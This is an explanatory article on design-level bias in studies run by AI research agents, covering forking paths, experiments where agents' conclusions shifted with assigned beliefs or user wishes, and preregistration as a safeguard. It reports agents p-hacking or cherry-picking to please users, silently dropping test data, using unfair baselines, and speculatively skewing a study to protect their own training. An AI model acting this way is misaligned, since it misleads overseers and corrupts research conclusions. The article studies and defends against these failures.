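# Detecting design-level bias when AI systems plan and run scientific experiments

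## What design-level bias is and how accurate results can mislead

An AI research agent plans a study, writes and runs the code, and reports the findings with little or no human help. Most are large language models with access to a computer. Early agents mainly did machine-learning research, but their use is spreading. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used coding agents, the general-purpose software on which many research agents run.

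The overseer of a study run by an AI agent is the person, team or separate AI system that must decide whether to trust it. Two obvious checks are whether the reported numbers match the computer's output and whether the code gives the same result when it runs again. A study can pass both and still mislead, because the agent chose which data to use, what to compare and which result would count as a success. Design-level bias is a systematic pull towards one conclusion that enters through choices of design, sample, analysis or interpretation rather than through false data. Steering means moving a conclusion through such choices, intentionally or not.

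### One study and its 36 possible results

In an invented study, a company asks an agent whether a new training method lowers a language model's rate of deceptive answers. The agent trains one copy of the model with the new method and another with the old one, which serves as the baseline. It asks both copies questions, and a separate language model, the judge, labels each answer deceptive or honest. The agent then reports one comparison, in which the judge labelled 120 of 1,000 answers deceptive under the old method and 90 of 1,000 under the new one, with a p-value of 0.03. The agent concludes that the new method works, and every number in its report is accurate.

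The effect size is the size of the difference, in this case three percentage points, or a quarter of the original rate. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the training method had no effect. Many readers mistake it for the probability that the method is useless. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. If there is no effect, and the analyst chose the analysis before seeing the data, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the result will be significant by chance one time in twenty. A null result gives no clear evidence of an effect. The effect may be absent, or the study may have been too small to detect it.

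A study's first design choice is its estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. This choice is easy to overlook and can change the answer by a factor of several. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, built an artificial data set on hospital prices after a merger, in which prices rose gradually and only in three of six departments. By the end of the period, the rise was about 8.3% in the affected departments and 4.17% across all departments. The average over the whole period after the merger, including the early months when prices had risen little, was 1.8% or 2.2%, depending on which standard method is used. An agent could truthfully report any of these four figures as "the effect of the merger".

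The invented study leaves four choices open, each with several options that a competent researcher could defend.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Short factual questions; role-played scenarios; long multi-step tasks | 3 |
| Judge model | Judge A; judge B | 2 |
| Tuning of the baseline | Settings from an earlier paper; a fresh search as thorough as the one for the new method | 2 |
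| Exclusions | Keep every answer; drop refusals; drop refusals and answers the judge marks as unclear | 3 |

Choices of this kind are called researcher degrees of freedom. A complete set of these choices, leading from data to result, is an analysis path, or specification. Multiplying the options gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 paths, and the report shows only one of them.

### Fabrication, coding errors and noise

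When an agent fabricates results, an overseer can find a mismatch between the paper and the experiment's files. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 computer-science papers and compared each paper with the files its experiments had produced. Results failed to match in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex and 77% of those by the Chinese agent Kimi Code, though both agents ran models that have since been replaced by newer ones. They separately counted experiments that were too small and experiments that left out parts of the agent's own plan. These failures are closer to design-level bias, although a small experiment does not necessarily favour either side unless someone reads too much into its results.

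A study can also report its experiments accurately and still be poorly designed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 of model use each, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. Beforehand, 7 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agent would p-hack (try several analyses and report the one that reaches significance) or cherry-pick its results. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. One of the graders, David Africa, nonetheless wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

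Coding errors also differ from design-level bias, because correcting them fixes the result. In one of the same runs, a second test seemed to overturn the main finding until the agent rechecked its statistics and found a mistake. Design-level bias shifts results in the same direction every time, unlike random noise, which varies in direction from run to run and shrinks as the sample grows. Collecting more data therefore only makes the wrong answer look more certain when the design is biased.

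### Where a choice can tilt a study

Bias can begin with the choice of research question. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied was asked to design a detector for distribution shift, a tool that warns when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. When its early detectors failed, the agent wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not abstain. Such choices can narrow a field when they are repeated across many studies. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites evidence that research agents explore a smaller range of questions than people do.

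*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) gives the clearest example of bias in choosing a sample. It tested two open-source systems on an artificial task that could not have been in either system's training data. One of them, The AI Scientist v2, had to pick 4 of 20 test sets without being told that they covered five levels of difficulty. When it could see the best earlier score on each set, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level. Without those scores, the share was 18.0%, about what random choice would give.

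A comparison can mislead even when its measurements are accurate, if the baseline is set up unfairly. In the other project that Kirgis and colleagues followed, the agent's main claim was that its method of controlling a model's persona beat a rival method. The claim no longer held once the rival received the same training budget. To its credit, the agent ran that test itself, after an automated reviewer had rejected its draft. Had it stopped earlier, the paper would have reported the unfair comparison as its main result.

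An AI system may replace the measure it was told to use. Luo and colleagues specified two ways of scoring accuracy, but in 16 of 40 runs The AI Scientist v2 used neither, reporting other standard scores or ones it had devised itself. They found no sign that the systems picked whichever score made their results look best, so this is evidence of arbitrary choice, not of consistent bias in one direction. When a language model does the measuring, as the judge does in the invented study, whoever designs the study can also choose which model to use. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) uses its title phrase for false conclusions that arise from how researchers configure a model to annotate data. This differs from p-hacking because the configuration affects the data themselves, before any analysis begins.

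Exclusions can be harder to detect because the paper may not mention what the agent left out. Luo and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in one test set, so no sound method should have scored much above 70%. In one run, the second system, Agent Laboratory, reported 71%. The excess is small, but the code showed that the agent had used only part of the test data, and its paper did not mention this.

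The stopping point matters for exploration as well as for data collection. The agent in the persona project had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, and stopped after five hours without testing the other two.

The statistical model determines what the analysis adjusts for. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned agents opposing views on immigration and gave them the same survey data on support for the welfare state. Two of the agents obtained almost the same slightly negative estimate from a simple regression over all countries, then responded in different ways, either of which could be justified from a textbook. The agent with the anti-immigration view took the estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support. The other attributed it to differences between countries and added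 fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself over time.

The decision rule comes last, and it defines in advance which results will count as support for the hypothesis. The agent that declared shift detectors impossible had tested a handful of signals from inside the model and found none that worked. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the inference a "proof by example". If the agent had written a rule beforehand, it would have had to specify how many failures, and of what kinds, are enough to show that no useful signal exists.

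### How small freedoms add up

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which predates research agents, is the standard demonstration of how such choices affect error rates. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn generated 15,000 sets of random numbers, so that any effect they found would be false, and analysed them as a psychologist with flexible methods might. They started with an experiment with two groups of 20 people. With one fixed test, 5% of the samples should give a significant result.

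| Freedom allowed | Samples with at least one p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Two related outcome measures, tested separately and as an average | 9.5% |
| Ten more people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| With or without an adjustment for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Three conditions, compared in pairs or all together | 12.6% |
| All four freedoms | 60.7% |

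None of the four looks like misconduct, yet together they make a false finding more likely than not. To show this, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment and reported that students became almost a year and a half younger after listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles (p = 0.040). Every statement in the report was true, but it left out a third song, many other questions, and the fact that the team had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants. It also gave only the analysis that adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

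The same arithmetic applies to the invented study. Suppose the new training method does nothing and the 36 paths are independent. Each path has a 95% chance of staying above the threshold, so the chance that at least one falls below it is 1 − 0.95^36, or about 84%. Half of those false alarms would show the new method making deception worse. If we count only results that favour the method, each path has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975^36, or about 60%.

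Real paths are correlated, which lowers both figures. Two paths that differ only in the exclusion rule share most of their answers, and two competent judges agree on most labels, so such paths tend to succeed or fail together. In Simmons and colleagues' first row, three overlapping tests gave a false positive 9.5% of the time, whereas three independent tests would give one about 14% of the time. If the choice of judge, tuning and exclusions hardly mattered in the invented study, its 36 paths would behave like three, one for each test set, and the 84% would fall to about 14%. Finding the actual figure requires running the paths, which is the idea behind multiverse analysis.

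Leaving the baseline untuned is different from trying many paths until one gives a favourable result by chance. If the old method would perform better after a proper search for settings, comparing the new method with the untuned version measures a real difference, but not the one the company asked about. The result will favour the new method in run after run, so an agent needs to try only one path to get it.

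### Forking paths need no intent

An agent that runs only one analysis may still report a wrong p-value. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) distinguishes a researcher who tries many tests and reports the best from one who performs a single test but would have performed a different one had the data looked different. The second researcher may sincerely deny any p-hacking, but the p-value is still wrong because it depends on what would happen with other data, and with other data the researcher would have run a different analysis.

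Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better at a math problem when its setting suits their politics. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since one can argue that men are more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, since one can argue that women respond more to context. The researcher sees one of these patterns in the data and tests it once. Gunsilius and colleagues apply the point to AI agents, using a minimum-wage study as their example. An agent might examine the data and choose to study teenagers because their employment seems to respond more than adults' does. It can then describe and run its analysis perfectly and still report an invalid p-value.

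This raises the standard of evidence for an overseer. In 2016 the American Statistical Association stated that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing how many analyses the researchers conducted, and which. Gelman agreed in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016), but thought this was not enough, because one must also know which analyses they would have conducted on different data. A complete log of an agent's work cannot show this. Preregistration makes it unnecessary to know, because the analysis is fixed before anyone sees the data. An agent, unlike a person, can also be rerun from scratch on altered data to see which analyses it chooses. The problem already occurs in practice. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave four recent agents data without any real effects and asked for a compelling finding, the agents reported significant results in 54%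 to 98% of runs.

### Where the tilt comes from

Some design biases are habits that a model picked up in training. When Zhang and colleagues gave Codex and Kimi Code the same 13 topics, Codex wrote empirical studies 87% of the time, while Kimi Code proposed new methods in 79% of its papers. When Luo and colleagues asked Agent Laboratory to choose test sets from a list, it took the first four in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered. Such habits serve nobody's interest, but they can still favour a conclusion, for example if the list happens to begin with easy tests.

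Research agents may pick up a more worrying habit from the scientific literature, which has too few null results because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that agents inherit this publication bias and then amplify it. The essay defines a "null result gap" as the share of published claims that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successes and compares this with a project in which about 36% of 100 studies replicated, which gives a gap of 0.56. For example, an agent looking for ways to improve self-control would find a coherent body of positive work on ego depletion, the theory that willpower runs down with use, but might never retrieve the large 2016 replication that found little support for it.

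Chauhan then supposes that an agent favours positive evidence by a factor of 1.4 when it retrieves papers, 1.3 when it writes and 1.2 when an automated reviewer scores the result, which multiply to about 2.18. As Chauhan acknowledges, these factors are rounded estimates from neighbouring research, not measurements of a working agent. The replication rate is also only a rough measure of how many findings are true, since a replication can fail for many reasons. The mechanism is plausible, but its size is unknown, and there is evidence that it does not always determine what an agent concludes. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues observed began with marketable claims and gave them up for negative ones.

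Bias can also come from deference to the user. Allen and Peterson compared the request "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices" with "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and found that the wording changed the estimates of several leading models even though the data were identical. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) likewise warns that a researcher's stated expectation can shape an agent's analysis. Deference sometimes affects only a model's tone, so *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) scores changes in factual claims separately from changes in tone alone. This distinction is useful to an overseer reading an enthusiastic summary of a sound result.

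The agent might also have a stake of its own in the answer. Allen and Peterson point out that language models, unlike human researchers, have no careers or theories to protect. But the agent in the invented study may run on a copy of the model whose training is in question, and its report may influence how the company trains the next version. If earlier training left that model with a tendency to preserve its present behaviour, the tendency could affect how the agent designs the study. This is the most speculative of the possible origins, and none of the experiments described above tests for it.

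A design choice may look the same whatever caused it. Suppose the agent compares the new method with a baseline run at its old published settings. It may have learned the practice from other papers, responded to a company that plainly hoped for good news, or favoured an outcome that affects its own future training. The configuration file would be identical in each case, and the agent might give the same reason, that published settings make the result comparable with earlier work. Allen and Peterson describe the same difficulty with human analysts, whose mistakes and motives are hard to tell apart afterwards. An overseer can judge whether the baseline was fair without knowing the cause. To find the cause, someone has to run the agent many times, changing the user's wishes or the agent's apparent stake, and see whether the choice of baseline changes too.

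## How AI agents reach different conclusions from the same data

Researchers can test how much a conclusion varies by giving many copies of an agent the same data and question, and changing only the beliefs assigned to the agent or what the user wants. Several groups did this in 2026. Most built on earlier experiments with human researchers, which show how much disagreement to expect without AI.

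### The human baseline

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams used the same data to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, which repeatedly asks people in many countries whether the government should provide jobs, health care, housing and other support. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Their conclusions varied less, with only 8 of 72 teams declaring the hypothesis supported, according to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026). The same paper reports that the share of a team's tests that favoured the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

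*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) studies 158 researchers in 71 teams, who had been asked for their position on immigration policy before the analysis began. Pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects of immigration on support for welfare, and anti-immigration teams reported more negative ones. The difference arose from the teams' choice of model. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, anti-immigration teams tended to measure the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) in a narrower set of countries, while pro-immigration teams tended to measure flows (how many people arrive in a given period) in a broader set. The working paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, also reports that participants who scored each other's methods gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side.

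Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, dispute this result. They reproduced the published numbers but found that a coding error had dropped 80 data points from four teams, which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. With the error corrected, the effect of ideology is no longer statistically significant. Other comparisons also suggest that the effect is small. When Alizadeh and colleagues sorted 71 teams into thirds by their views on immigration, the average estimate was −0.013 standard deviations in the most anti-immigration third and −0.001 in the middle third. In each of those thirds, 2 of 24 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis they were testing. Human teams disagree a great deal over these data, but it is still unsettled how much of the disagreement comes from ideology.

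### Disagreement without any assigned view

Agents also disagree when given identical instructions. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, ran 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each copy worked alone and answered six questions about how the market had changed, including whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other sixty counted shares and found a decline of about 5% a year. The price of SPY roughly doubled over the period, so trading could rise in dollars while it fell in shares. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the agents' answers.

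The agents agreed much more closely when the instructions defined the measure. For the quoted bid-ask spread, which the instructions described as the difference between the best asking price and the best bid, all 150 agents found a decrease. The middle half of their estimates spanned 0.43 percentage points a year, compared with 10.69 for volume.

The company's question about the "rate of deceptive answers" in the invented study was similarly ambiguous. Suppose the new training method also raises the number of refusals from 50 to 300 out of 1,000 questions, and the judge never labels a refusal deceptive. The deception rate then falls from 12% to 9% across all responses but rises slightly among the questions the model answered, from 12.6% (120 of 950) to 12.9% (90 of 700). Two agents could each report one of these comparisons accurately and disagree about whether the method helps.

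An agent's choices also depend on the model it runs on. One of Gao and Xiao's questions was whether the market had become more efficient, meaning that past prices are less useful for predicting future ones. Of the 100 agents running Sonnet 4.6, 87 used autocorrelation, which measures whether one price movement predicts the next. All 50 agents running Opus 4.6 used a variance ratio, which compares price swings over short and long intervals. Gao and Xiao call such stable preferences "empirical styles". Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar difference in the immigration data. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used logistic regression, while Claude Code used each in 70% of its runs. Agreement among ten copies of one model may therefore reflect the model's style more than the strength of the evidence.

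Agents can also leave whole families of methods untried. All 150 agents estimated change by fitting a trend over time. In the human study on which Gao and Xiao modelled theirs, 58% of teams used relative changes from one period to the next, which no agent tried. However, the two studies used different data and mostly different questions, and the wording of the instructions may have led the agents to fit a trend.

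Gao and Xiao then tried two ways of bringing the agents' results closer together. First, two AI reviewers critiqued each report, and the agent revised it. Many agents changed their work substantially, and 42% renamed or replaced a measure, but the overall spread hardly moved because the changes went in different directions. Next, each agent saw the five reports with the highest ratings. On some questions the spread fell by 80% or more, mainly because agents imitated those reports. On trading volume, where the five reports were themselves divided, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. This agreement adds nothing to the evidence, because the agents copied a measure without working out whether it suited the question better.

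### Agents with opposing beliefs

Unprompted agents vary in their conclusions, which leaves room to steer them towards a particular one. Miao and colleagues tested whether giving agents a belief is enough to do this. They chose four questions that divide human researchers: the effect of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question they wrote two short paragraphs stating opposing beliefs and gave each paragraph to 20 agents. All the agents ran on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and received the same data and the same instruction to analyse them rigorously. No prompt asked for p-hacking or for a particular result.

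Each agent worked through ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. After the tenth round it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. A complete run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

On the immigration question, the agents' estimates on the two sides differed by 0.020 on average. Each estimate is the change in the probability that a person supports government provision when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. If that share rose by five points, the two sides would disagree by ten percentage points about the effect on public support. The gap among 42 human teams with a stated position was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. However, the human figure is based on Borjas and Breznau's data, and Auspurg and Brüderl's criticism may affect it too.

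The agents differed from one another much more than human teams did in how certain their findings looked. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction usually counts as significant. The z-statistics of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for human teams. A reader judging by statistical significance would therefore see a much sharper conflict between the agents.

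Miao and colleagues also checked whether the gap depended on a real effect. They shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey wave, which breaks any systematic link with attitudes to welfare. The two sides still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008, two-fifths the size of the original.

Opposing beliefs also produced gaps on the other three questions. On immigration, similar gaps appeared when Codex with GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Code. They also appeared when every agent had to estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on a combined score for welfare support. Giving every agent the same estimand is therefore not enough to prevent steering, because agents can still choose the sample, the control variables and the statistical model.

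Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could divide the gap between the two sides into exploration and selection. Exploration is the part that develops as agents decide what to try next. The two sides' average results were almost identical in the first round on all four questions, then drifted apart over the next nine rounds. Selection is the further shift when an agent picks one model to report. On every question, the chosen model fitted the agent's belief better than the average model from the tenth round did. Both parts contributed substantially on all four questions.

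In the immigration logs, agents reached different results partly by choosing different measures of immigration. Statistical models that used immigrant stocks tended to give negative results, and those that used flows tended to give positive ones. The odds that a pro-immigration agent used flows were 2.2 times those of an anti-immigration agent. Borjas and Breznau reported the same division among human teams.

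Single choices are harder to interpret. The pro-immigration agent that added country fixed effects after an unwelcome estimate looks as if it was trying to avoid the result. But across all the agents' models, country fixed effects made a negative conclusion somewhat more likely, so an overseer who saw only that step could have inferred little about which conclusion the agent was working toward.

### Why reviewers passed the reports

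Miao and colleagues next tested whether reviewers would object to the final analyses. An AI agent first checked each analysis and repaired its statistical tests where necessary. Codex then read a structured summary of the outcome, sample, control variables and model, and looked for any error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of 160 analyses (86%), and pass rates did not differ significantly between the two sides of any question. The gaps reported above come only from analyses that passed.

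Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field also judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. They did not know that an AI had produced the work or which belief the AI had been given. Thirty-one of the 40 received a pass from at least two of their three reviewers. Individual reviewers passed only 69% on average and often disagreed, so the line between a defensible analysis and a flawed one is uncertain.

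The AI reviewer reached the same verdict as the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). Miao and colleagues call this moderate agreement, based on a statistic designed for cases where most items pass. But two reviewers who passed analyses at random, one 86% of the time and the other 78%, would agree about as often. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that most of these analyses look acceptable, but weaker evidence that the AI reviewer can tell sound analyses from unsound ones.

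The reviewers never saw the other 99 models that each agent had fitted, so they could not tell whether the reported result was typical. To fill this gap, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which shows where a reported result falls among the results of other defensible analyses. The review also compared only agents given opposing beliefs. Human teams with strong views in either direction tended to receive lower marks for method. To test whether this holds for agents, reviewers would have to compare both sides with agents given no belief.

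### A change of verdict with similar estimates

An agent can also be steered after its calculations, when it interprets the results. Alizadeh and colleagues examined this step in a paper also listed as *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* They gave the immigration hypothesis to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent wrote a plan before running any analysis and had to carry it out as written. It then chose one of three verdicts: the hypothesis is supported, it is not supported, or the data cannot test it.

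Each agent ran 20 times on each of three versions of the prompt. The first version was neutral. The second began by describing the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favours tougher immigration laws. The third told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

Under the neutral prompt, the agents planned more models than human teams had, but they differed in how closely they kept to the plan.

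| Group | Average number of models planned | Models run, relative to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 9.8 | 1.8 times as many |
| Claude Code | 20.3 | 2.6 times as many |
| Codex | 18.6 | About the same |

The Codex average covers a wide range, from 2 models in some runs to 58 in another. Claude Code exceeded its plan in every run, and one run produced 107 models. The planned figure counts only pairings of an outcome with a measure of immigration. Claude Code's plans also listed many robustness checks, so some of the extra models were probably planned. Even so, an overseer who read only the main design would have expected about 20 results, but the agent had more than 50 to draw on when it wrote its conclusion.

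The stated belief had no detectable effect on the estimates. Both agents' average estimates moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, very slightly away from the belief. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 neutral runs and 5 of 20 runs with the belief, while Codex supported it in 3 and 4 runs, respectively. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. Alizadeh and colleagues say that the belief reorganised the agents' methods, with Claude Code adding countries and Codex adding fixed effects, but none of these individual shifts was statistically detectable either.

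The instruction to select supporting results raised Claude Code's support verdicts from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, but raised Codex's only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates changed far less than its verdicts. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error. An overseer who checked only those estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect on Claude Code.

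Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule, such as requiring a significant negative effect in at least four of six outcomes, compared with 8 under the instruction. Of the 12 runs without a rule under the instruction, at least 10 ended in support, compared with 2 of 9 under the neutral prompt.

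Missing rules are only part of the explanation. At most 12 of the 18 runs that ended in support lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also ended in support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. Two other changes help explain this difference. The number of plans with a rule that required several outcomes to agree fell from 6 to 2, and the number of conclusions that quoted a rule fell from 10 to 2. In three runs the agent openly relaxed the standard, in one case by counting a p-value of 0.10 as support.

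Suppose the agent in the invented study tries all three test sets and finds less deception in the role-played scenarios but no clear change in the other two. Under a rule that requires improvement on at least two sets, the result is negative. Without such a rule, the agent can call the role-played scenarios the most realistic test and declare success. The overseer needs to check that a rule exists, that it is strict enough for a study to fail, and that the agent applied it in reaching its conclusion.

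### Why a belief mattered in one study and not in the other

Miao and colleagues found that a belief alone was enough to change the results, while Alizadeh and colleagues found no detectable shift when they tested the same question with largely the same survey. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code with Opus 4.7; Codex with GPT-5.5 |
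| Comparison | Two opposing beliefs | One belief against a neutral prompt |
| When the agent chose its models | Over ten rounds, with earlier results in view | In a plan, before any analysis |
| What the researchers compared | The one model each agent reported | The average of all models, and the verdict |
| Runs per agent and prompt | 20 | 20 |

The most plausible explanation is when the agents see results. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the two sides were almost identical in the first round, before the agents had seen any results, and diverged only afterwards. Agents that write their plan first are in a similar position, because they plan before seeing results. This evidence is indirect, because neither team ran the same agent both with and without a plan.

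Reporting one model instead of many probably matters too. Choosing which model to report accounted for a substantial part of the gap in Miao and colleagues' study, and averaging over every model removes that part. Selection cannot be the whole explanation, because the averages of the tenth-round models had also diverged. The studies also used different comparisons. If two opposing beliefs each shift results away from neutral by a similar amount, comparing one of them with a neutral prompt would show only about half of the gap between them.

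Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps with Codex and GPT-5.4, so the effect is not limited to Sonnet 4.6. However, neither team tried the other's models under its own procedure, and the newer models may be harder to steer this way. The teams' prompts also differed, and the effect of that difference is untested. Miao and colleagues reminded their agents of their perspective before every round and told them to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once and also told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect.

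The null result is also uncertain because the samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect on verdicts. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, Claude Code's support verdicts would have had to rise from 2 of 20 to 9 of 20 to be statistically significant. If a belief had raised the true rate from 10% to 30%, the test would probably have missed the effect.

A third experiment complicates the explanation based on timing. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four older models on three data sets. They told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and others that it was probably true. The difference between the two groups was modest, even though these agents could look at results as they worked and each reported one main estimate. Those two conditions are therefore not always enough to turn a belief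 into a large bias.

The studies also differ in how much searching they required. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 models, while Bertran and colleagues set no quota. If fitting more models gives an agent's belief more influence over its conclusion, agents will become easier to steer as computing gets cheaper and they try more models. None of the three studies tested this, but researchers could do so simply by giving agents the same belief and varying only the number of models they must fit.

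### From a hint to an instruction

Two of the five prompts that Bertran and colleagues tested told the agent to look for evidence in favour of the hypothesis, and the stronger of the two encouraged outright p-hacking. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical prompt and the one that encouraged p-hacking, depending on the data set. An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and rejected runs with serious faults. It rejected more than half of the runs under the two prompts that asked for favourable evidence and 21% to 23% of the others. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences but did not eliminate them.

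The user's stated goal lies between a belief and an instruction to search. Besides the two requests about hospital prices described above, Allen and Peterson tried a third, from a user who wanted to show that prices did not rise. They collected 2,160 responses from 14 models, and half of the responses used a version of the data relabelled as shops and revenue. Because they knew the true effects, they could measure accuracy separately from stability. They defined accuracy as how close a model came to the true effects under the neutral request, and stability as how little its estimate fell when the user wanted to show no rise.

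More accurate models were often less stable. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, four of the leading models at the time, cut their estimates sharply when the user hoped for no effect. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that knows more methods has more ways to reach a desired answer, and may also be better at guessing what the user wants. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not establish the cause. The stability measure divides the change in the estimate by the neutral estimate, so it can vary widely for a weak model whose neutral estimate is close to zero.

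More recent results do not all follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported a significant result in 74% of runs on the data Gunsilius and colleagues used, which contained no real effects. The stronger Opus 5.5 did so in 54%, which is better but still poor. The two experiments measure different things, namely how far a model shifts towards a stated answer and how often it reports an effect in noise. Neither supports the assumption that choosing a more capable agent will remove the problem.

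Miao and colleagues summarise the Stanford working paper *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) and work by Bertran and colleagues. According to their summary, explicit prompts that got round the models' safeguards could make agents inflate their estimates, while ordinary or merely directional requests shifted the estimates only modestly.

The room for steering also depends on the study's design, and randomisation does not necessarily remove it. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the 66-point difference came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the 34-point difference came from survey data on television news and political views. They suggest that the strength of the underlying effects may explain the contrast. Randomisation determines who receives the treatment but not how the data are analysed, and the agents still differed in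 how they handled recorded times of zero, which characteristics they adjusted for and how they modelled differences between developers.

Giving agents a detailed specification can make their results vary much less. The third data set concerned whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Of the 29 human teams that had already analysed this question, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents one team's documented method and allowed them to depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's original figure, and the choices the documentation left open did not change the conclusion.

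## Fixing the analysis plan before the data are seen

The agents in the football experiment agreed because they all started from one documented method. This agreement does not guard against bias if whoever chose the method already knew which results it gives. Preregistration addresses this problem by having the researcher record the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, with a timestamp, before seeing the data. If an agent then follows the plan, the p-value can be interpreted in the usual way.

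The practice is oldest in medicine, where the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists and economists adopted it later, after many published findings failed to replicate.

### What the plan has to fix

A plan for the invented study of deceptive answers needs at least nine entries.

| Entry | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
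| Estimand | Deceptive answers as a share of all questions asked, new method minus old |
| Sample | 1,000 role-played scenarios, which the overseer draws at random from a larger pool |
| Exclusions | None; refusals stay in the total, and the report also gives their number |
| Baseline | The old method, after a search for settings as thorough as the one for the new method |
| Measure | Labels from judge A, with its exact version and full prompt |
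| Statistical model | Two-sided test for a difference between two proportions |
| Number of tests | One |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 1,000 scenarios per model, with no results visible earlier |
| Decision rule | Support only if the new rate is lower, p is below 0.05 and refusals rise by at most two percentage points |

These entries reduce the 36 analysis paths to one. One can test each entry by asking whether two programmers who had only the plan would write code that gives the same number. An entry such as "Measure deception with a language model" would fail this test.

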